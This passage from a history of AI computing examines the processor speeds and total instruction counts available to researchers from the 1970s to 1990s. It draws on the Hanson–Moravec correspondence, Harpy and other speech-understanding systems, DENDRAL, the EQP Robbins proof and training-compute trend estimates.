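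The S-1 Mark IIA worked well enough to run TAK. It took 0.58 seconds in mid-November 1983, 0.32 by 5 December and 0.295 by the following March, presumably because the Lisp compiler was improving. In March it was still only 1.7 times as fast as SAIL's KL10, but it was using one processor, because Gabriel's version of TAK could not use several. The S-1's memory was a bigger advance, at 128 million nine-bit bytes, about ten times as much as the KL10's.

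The third-generation S-1 would have had up to 256 processors and four extra bits in every word to help with Lisp, but Livermore never built it. The S-1 shows that AI researchers were interested in supercomputers, but there is little evidence that it let them run programs much faster than they already could.

Evidence of AI projects with regular time on a Cray is also scarce. The TAK result shows that a version of Portable Standard Lisp ran on the Cray-1, but the benchmark needed only a fraction of a second, not the regular access that a months-long research project would need. Evidence of AI research on the CDC 6600 may be easier to find. Forest Baskett, McCarthy's partner in the S-1 proposal, had earlier helped write a time-sharing system for the University of Texas's 6600s, so at least one university could give its researchers access to a computer of that class.

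### Hanson's objection and Moravec's reply

Hanson meant his question about the typical and the fastest machine as a dilemma. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could greatly speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If progress depends on the fastest computer any AI researcher can use, Moravec needed to show how fast that computer was between 1960 and 1990.

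Moravec thought AI researchers had slow computers mainly because the field never had enough money to buy a supercomputer, let alone maintain one. Only a handful existed, and most were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Even the US weather service had to make do with cheaper machines.

This argument is convincing for a single laboratory. A Cray-1 cost as much as nine KL10 systems, and DEC had given SAIL its one KL10. The argument is less convincing for the field as a whole after 1983, when Strategic Computing began.

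Moravec's minor reason was that McCarthy and others did not believe more power was necessary and passed this attitude on to generations of students. McCarthy leaned towards that view in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, and Moravec later recalled McCarthy's joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. But McCarthy's opinion clearly did not stop his own laboratory, SAIL, from wanting faster computers, since it designed the Super Foonly and then worked on the S-1.

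In 1976 Moravec had suggested other motives for keeping quiet about the shortage. One was the fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding if researchers admitted how much computing power they needed. He also accused influential people of scientific snobbery, saying they hoped to discover laws of intelligence, as physicists discover laws of nature, and looked down on problems of scale and engineering.

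Hanson added that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because computer speed limited progress there. They chose problems where they thought progress was limited by how much knowledge a program had. Moravec called this a giant mistake, because he believed that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as a great deal of knowledge. Even if the researchers were mistaken, their choice helps explain what laboratories bought, since people who expected to spend years writing down facts and rules had little reason to put their whole budget into one fast processor.

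### Ninety-nine laboratories out of a hundred

Moravec also estimated that Hanson's proposal, to confiscate the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites and give it to the remaining 1 percent, would have left each remaining site with 100 times as much computing power. He called this "about a seven year advantage".

A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so the seven-year advantage is correct if computing power doubles every year, as Moravec thought it did in 1998. But Hanson had asked about 1960 to 1990. At Moravec's rate for the 1980s, a doubling every 18 months, the advantage would have been ten years, and at his rate for the decades before that, thirteen. By his figures, pooling therefore looks better during the freeze than he acknowledged.

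He expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that the remaining researchers would still be better off, since a tenth of the money split among a hundredth of the researchers would give each ten times as much.

Neither of them mentioned that a hundred confiscated PDP-10s do not make one computer that runs a program a hundred times as fast. The money would have had to go into a single fast machine before anyone bought the small ones, and small processors often gave more computing per dollar. In his 1976 essay, Moravec argued that a million dollars bought far more raw power as a thousand microcomputers than as one large processor. By McCallum's ratings, a thousand of the LSI-11s he had in mind would have totalled about 19 MIPS, compared with 1.5 for a KL10. But a program would have had to use all thousand at once to benefit.

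Ten days after estimating the seven-year advantage, Moravec sent Hanson a simple model of the trade-off between people and computers. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a 100-MIPS workstation with support. He also assumed that a computer's power is proportional to its cost, that the price of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. In this model, a thousand researchers with a workstation each cost $200 million a year, and their computers become fast enough in year 20. The same budget could give fewer people faster computers.

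The table gives his four cases. He shared out the dismissed researchers' computers but did not spend their salaries on more computing, so the last two columns show the effect of spending that money on computers too.

| Researchers | Computing each (multiples) | Year the computers are fast enough | Computing each, with salaries spent too | Year, with salaries spent too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
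| 500 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 18 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 199 | 13 |

Dismissing 990 of 1,000 people brings the date forward by only six or seven years, because prices fall so quickly that everyone else soon catches up. The remaining ten would also have to make all the necessary discoveries themselves, which Moravec did not believe they could do. He thought AI would come from trial and error by many people, with a lot of luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Supercomputers also had less software and were less reliable than standard machines.

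Hanson called this the start of a model. Calculating the best research plan would also require a forecast of hardware prices and a rule for how the number of successful experiments depends on the number of researchers and the power of their computers. He pointed out that if adding researchers never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

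### What existed and what laboratories bought

Moravec's final position gives a reason to plot the typical computer. If progress comes from many people trying many things, a supercomputer that one group borrows for a weekend matters less than the machines everyone uses daily. But he never supplied the record of the fastest machines that Hanson had asked for, and his own examples are evidence against a plateau in that record. They include the CDC and Cray computers used for chess and the CM-2, on which his own program reached 40 MIPS.

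A lack of money explains fairly well why everyone else did not have faster machines in the 1970s. It stopped the Super Foonly and kept SUMEX from buying a KL10 when its first KI10 was overloaded.

By the 1980s DARPA, the largest funder, could choose between one fast computer and many slower ones for about the same price. The thirty Symbolics 3600s it approved in March 1984 cost $2.76 million. In 1983 a CDC Cyber 170/875, which McCallum rates at 11 times the speed of a VAX, cost $2.85 million. If a 3600 was about as fast as a KL10, a program with the Cyber to itself might have run seven times as fast as on a 3600. But if all thirty researchers had run programs on the Cyber at once, each would have received less than 0.4 MIPS, about a quarter of what a 3600 provided. They would also have lost the Symbolics software for writing Lisp. DARPA's purchase was sensible for most of its researchers,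 but it left all thirty without a computer much faster than 1 MIPS.

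## How much computation a whole project used

A researcher who could not get a faster computer could still run a slow one for longer, or run several at once. A single 1-MIPS computer left running for a 30-day month executes

1 million × 60 × 60 × 24 × 30 = 2.6 trillion instructions

which is 720 times as many as it executes in an hour. Two projects with identical computers can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred in how much they compute.

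Moravec himself sometimes converted running time into speed. In his 1998 paper, he estimated that a robot would need 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter, based on programs that did it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. An hour at that speed is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would execute in 3.6 seconds. He had no data for harder problems because, he wrote, "research careers are too short" and computer memories too small.

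### A speech project planned for 100 MIPS

In 1971 Newell and other scientists recommended that ARPA fund five years of research on understanding speech. They wanted a program that could follow connected sentences from many speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, and misunderstand fewer than one sentence in ten. The program was to answer in "a few times real-time" on a 100-MIPS machine. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy converts this to about 300 million instructions per second of speech.

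No AI laboratory had a 100-MIPS machine in 1971 or for a long time afterwards. Such a machine would have been about 260 times as fast as a KA10, and personal computers did not reach that speed until about 1995. But because the planners had in effect limited the number of instructions, a group could meet the target on a much slower computer by waiting longer for the answer.

Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon met it in September 1976 with a program called Harpy. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, explains how Harpy worked. Before anyone spoke, a compiler combined the grammar, the possible pronunciations of every word and the ways sounds change where words meet into a single network of 15,000 points. Each path from start to finish was one permitted way of saying a sentence.

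To recognise a sentence, Harpy divided the sound into short segments and matched them against the network from left to right. After each segment it kept only the best-scoring path and any others with scores close to it, so it typically matched only about 3 percent of the network. When several paths scored almost equally, it kept more of them and slowed down, so the amount of computation varied between sentences.

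The table compares the main systems from the end of the project. The Carnegie Mellon group also built Hearsay-II, in which separate programs for sounds, words and grammar exchanged tentative results. BBN built HWIM, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the remaining system. The last two columns show the time needed on a KA10 (0.38 MIPS) and a KL10 (1.8 MIPS) with no other users, calculated from the instruction counts.

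| System | Million instructions per second of speech | Sentences misunderstood | Times slower than speech on a KA10 | On a KL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 target | 300 | Under 10% | 790 | 170 |
| Harpy | 28 | 5% | 74 | 16 |
| Hearsay-II | 85 | 9% or 26% | 220 | 47 |
| SDC | 92 | 76% | 240 | 51 |
| HWIM | 500 | 56% | 1,320 | 280 |

Hearsay-II has two error rates because the group tested it with both a simpler and a more complex grammar. Erman and colleagues warn that comparing the systems is extremely difficult because most differed in their tasks, speakers and recording conditions. Three months later, Hearsay-II needed only 60 million instructions for each second of speech.

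Harpy thus used less than a tenth of the planned computation. On a 100-MIPS machine, it would have processed speech faster than it was spoken. Reddy mentions Harpy running on a KA10, where one second of speech would have taken 74 seconds to process. If the KA10 really ran at 1 MIPS, as Moravec thought, it would have taken 28 seconds.

A sentence of 2.6 seconds, the average length in one of Hearsay-II's tests, would have needed

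28 million × 2.6 = 73 million instructions

or a little over three minutes on a KA10. The final test of Harpy used 184 sentences from five people. If they were equally long, the whole test came to about 13 billion instructions. That is ten hours on a KA10, or two on a KL10, so the group could repeat it overnight after changing the program.

Compiling the network took far more. Erman and colleagues give 13 hours of processor time on a KL10, which comes to

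13 × 3,600 × 1.8 million = 84 billion instructions

This is as much computation as recognising 50 minutes of speech, and it would have taken a KA10 more than two and a half days. The group could then use the network for any number of sentences. But they presumably had to compile it again whenever they changed the vocabulary or grammar, and the computation needed rose steeply as the permitted language became more complex.

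Computation did not rise steadily during the project. Hearsay-I, which Reddy describes as one of the first systems for connected speech, used 3 to 15 million instructions per second of speech in 1972 and got 69 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon used 14 to 50 million in 1974 and got 51 percent wrong. Dragon followed every path through its network, whereas Harpy dropped most of them. Harpy's 28 million was in the middle of Dragon's range, but its task had a larger vocabulary than some of the earlier ones.

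### Other ways to run Harpy

Carnegie Mellon also tried to shorten the wait by running Harpy on C.mmp, a multiprocessor computer built at the university. According to Reddy, by about 1977 Oleinick had a version that ran faster than real time for several tasks. These tasks were probably smaller than the 1,011-word task, which would have needed more than 28 MIPS to keep up with the speaker.

Another version ran the full vocabulary on a PDP-11/40E, a minicomputer. The network was too large for main memory, so the program kept it on disk and loaded pieces as needed. This version was about as fast and accurate as Harpy on a KA10. It is an example of what Moravec described, a cheaper machine doing the same work at the same speed.

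The university had also designed a much faster processor for speech and vision. *Harp* (Reddy, Rosen and colleagues, 1978) describes an addition to a PDP-11 that would start a new instruction every 40 nanoseconds, or 25 million a second, using parts that cost $5,000 to $10,000. The team finished the design in 1975 and built enough of a prototype to be confident of the speed, but never built a complete working system.

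In simulation, Harp ran the innermost part of Dragon 57 times as fast as a PDP-10 and smoothed pictures 200 times as fast. The comparison favours Harp, because the PDP-10 programs were written in a high-level language and the Harp programs in its own machine-level code. Harp's fast memory held only 64 numbers and at most 256 instructions, so it could have run a short loop that a program repeats millions of times, but an ordinary computer would have had to do the rest. Like SAIL's Super Foonly, Harp shows that an AI laboratory in the 1970s could design a machine faster than one MIPS but had trouble getting it finished.

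### Weeks of running time

A shared computer limited how long a project could run as well as how fast. DENDRAL, the largest user of SUMEX-AIM, received 957 processor hours in the year to April 1980, or about

957 × 3,600 × 0.72 million = 2.5 trillion instructions

A private 1-MIPS workstation running continuously could execute 31.5 trillion instructions in a year. That is nearly thirteen times as many as the whole DENDRAL project had used, although the processor was only 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the increase came from having the processor all year instead of for the equivalent of 40 days. Researchers no longer needed permission to run a computer day and night, though probably few kept a workstation busy all that time.

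A laboratory full of workstations offered still more. Moravec's holiday runs of learning programs, which he described to Hanson, each used a few dozen workstations and lasted weeks. He gave no dates, and the total depends heavily on which workstations he used. If he had thirty of them for two weeks, and each was a Sun-3 running at 2 MIPS, the total was

30 × 2 million × 14 × 86,400 = 73 trillion instructions

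Thirty workstations like the 20-MIPS Sparc-2 he had on his desk in 1992 would have provided ten times as much. Even the lower figure is 29 times DENDRAL's total for a year. Both are upper limits for that number of machines and days, since anyone who came in during the holidays would have used some of the processor time.

The method suited learning programs if each machine could try different settings or examples without waiting for the others, but it did not help a program that had to finish one step before starting the next.

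The proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996 took one long run on one computer. According to Moravec, the theorem prover EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS. That gives

50 million × 35 × 86,400 = 151 trillion instructions

EQP used five weeks, or 840 hours, of processor time, slightly less than DENDRAL had used in its year. EQP executed about 60 times as many instructions because its computer was about 70 times as fast.

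The same run would have taken about two years and eight months on a KL10 and more than twelve years on a KA10, with no other users on either machine, and nearly five years on a 1-MIPS workstation. Thirty such workstations could have finished it in 58 days if someone had found a way to divide the search for a proof evenly among them. A project of the late 1980s could therefore have done this much computation on ordinary machines, but only for a problem that divided well and was important enough to occupy them for two months.

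The table puts the totals together. For the holiday runs, the speed is that of all thirty machines combined.

| Work | Date | Speed (MIPS) | Running time | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, one sentence | 1976 | 0.38 | 3 minutes | 73 million |
| Harpy, 184 test sentences | 1976 | 0.38 | 10 hours | 13 billion |
| Harpy, compiling the network | 1976 | 1.8 | 13 hours | 84 billion |
| DENDRAL, one year's use | 1979–80 | 0.72 | 957 hours | 2.5 trillion |
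| Holiday run on Sun-3s | Late 1980s, if then | 60 | 2 weeks | 73 trillion |
| EQP, Robbins proof | 1996 | 50 | 5 weeks | 151 trillion |
| Holiday run on Sparc-2s | Early 1990s, if then | 600 | 2 weeks | 730 trillion |

The totals in the table cover different things. DENDRAL's covers everything its members did on the computer for a year, including editing and failed experiments. EQP's covers only the run that found the proof, and the project as a whole must have used more. The table therefore understates the increase between 1980 and 1996 in how much computation a project could use for a single calculation.

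### Sixty years of training runs

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) plotted how much computation was used to train (adjust to examples) 121 milestone learning systems from 1952 to 2022. Before about 2010, that computation doubled every 17 to 29 months. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez had already found a similar break between the two periods.

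The earlier rate is close to the rate at which computers in general were improving. Over the thirty years of Moravec's freeze, a doubling every 20 months would mean

2^(360 ÷ 20) = 2^18 = 262,144

times as much computation. The uncertainty is very large, however. At 29 months per doubling, the increase is about 5,000-fold, and at 17 months it is more than two millionfold. Moravec's hundred thousandfold for computers in general lies between them.

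The early trend is also based on few systems. Sevilla and colleagues used 98 of the 121 to calculate the trend from 2010 on, which leaves at most 23 for the 58 years before, and fewer still for the years before 1990. One or two unusual systems near either end could change the slope considerably.

Each point is also an estimate. One method multiplies the number of operations a program needs for one example by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Another multiplies the running time by the speed of the hardware, with some allowance for the difference between peak and delivered speed. For ALVINN, a road-following network trained on Warp, the first method gives about 0.84 trillion operations and the second, without that allowance, gives about 1.2 trillion. An error of that size hardly matters in a trend that covers many factors of ten, but a missing detail such as the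 number of passes could matter much more for a program from the 1950s or 1960s.

### How totals can rise on slow machines

Suppose a learning program in 1960 needed ten seconds on a 1-MIPS computer, and one in 1990 needed 30 days on a computer of the same speed. The second program used 259,200 times as much computation, which is almost exactly a doubling every 20 months, with no increase in processor speed.

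Real projects did not follow such a neat path, but they could greatly increase their running times. Early programs had to share scarce and expensive machines, while the owner of a workstation could let it run for weeks. Researchers could make this increase only once, because repeating it would turn a month-long run into one lasting about 21,000 years. Later growth in computation had to come from faster processors or more of them.

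Some of the growth before 1990 came from unusual hardware. Warp and the Connection Machine trained neural networks hundreds of times as fast as a VAX, so a single run on one of them could set a record even if every other computer in the laboratory ran at 1 MIPS. Such runs are likely to appear in a list of milestones, because milestones are chosen for being exceptional, but they would barely affect an average over all the machines in AI laboratories.

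The list also leaves out much AI research. People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, so it had essentially no training computation to record, however many hours it ran on SUMEX's computers. A laboratory that worked only on such programs could have had the same computer power for a decade while the training computation of learning systems rose.

A program can be trained on a different computer from the one that later runs it. Moravec expected robot makers to train their software on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any a robot could carry, and then copy the results into every robot. Harpy already used a similar division of work in 1976, when a KL10 spent 13 hours compiling a network that much slower computers could then use.
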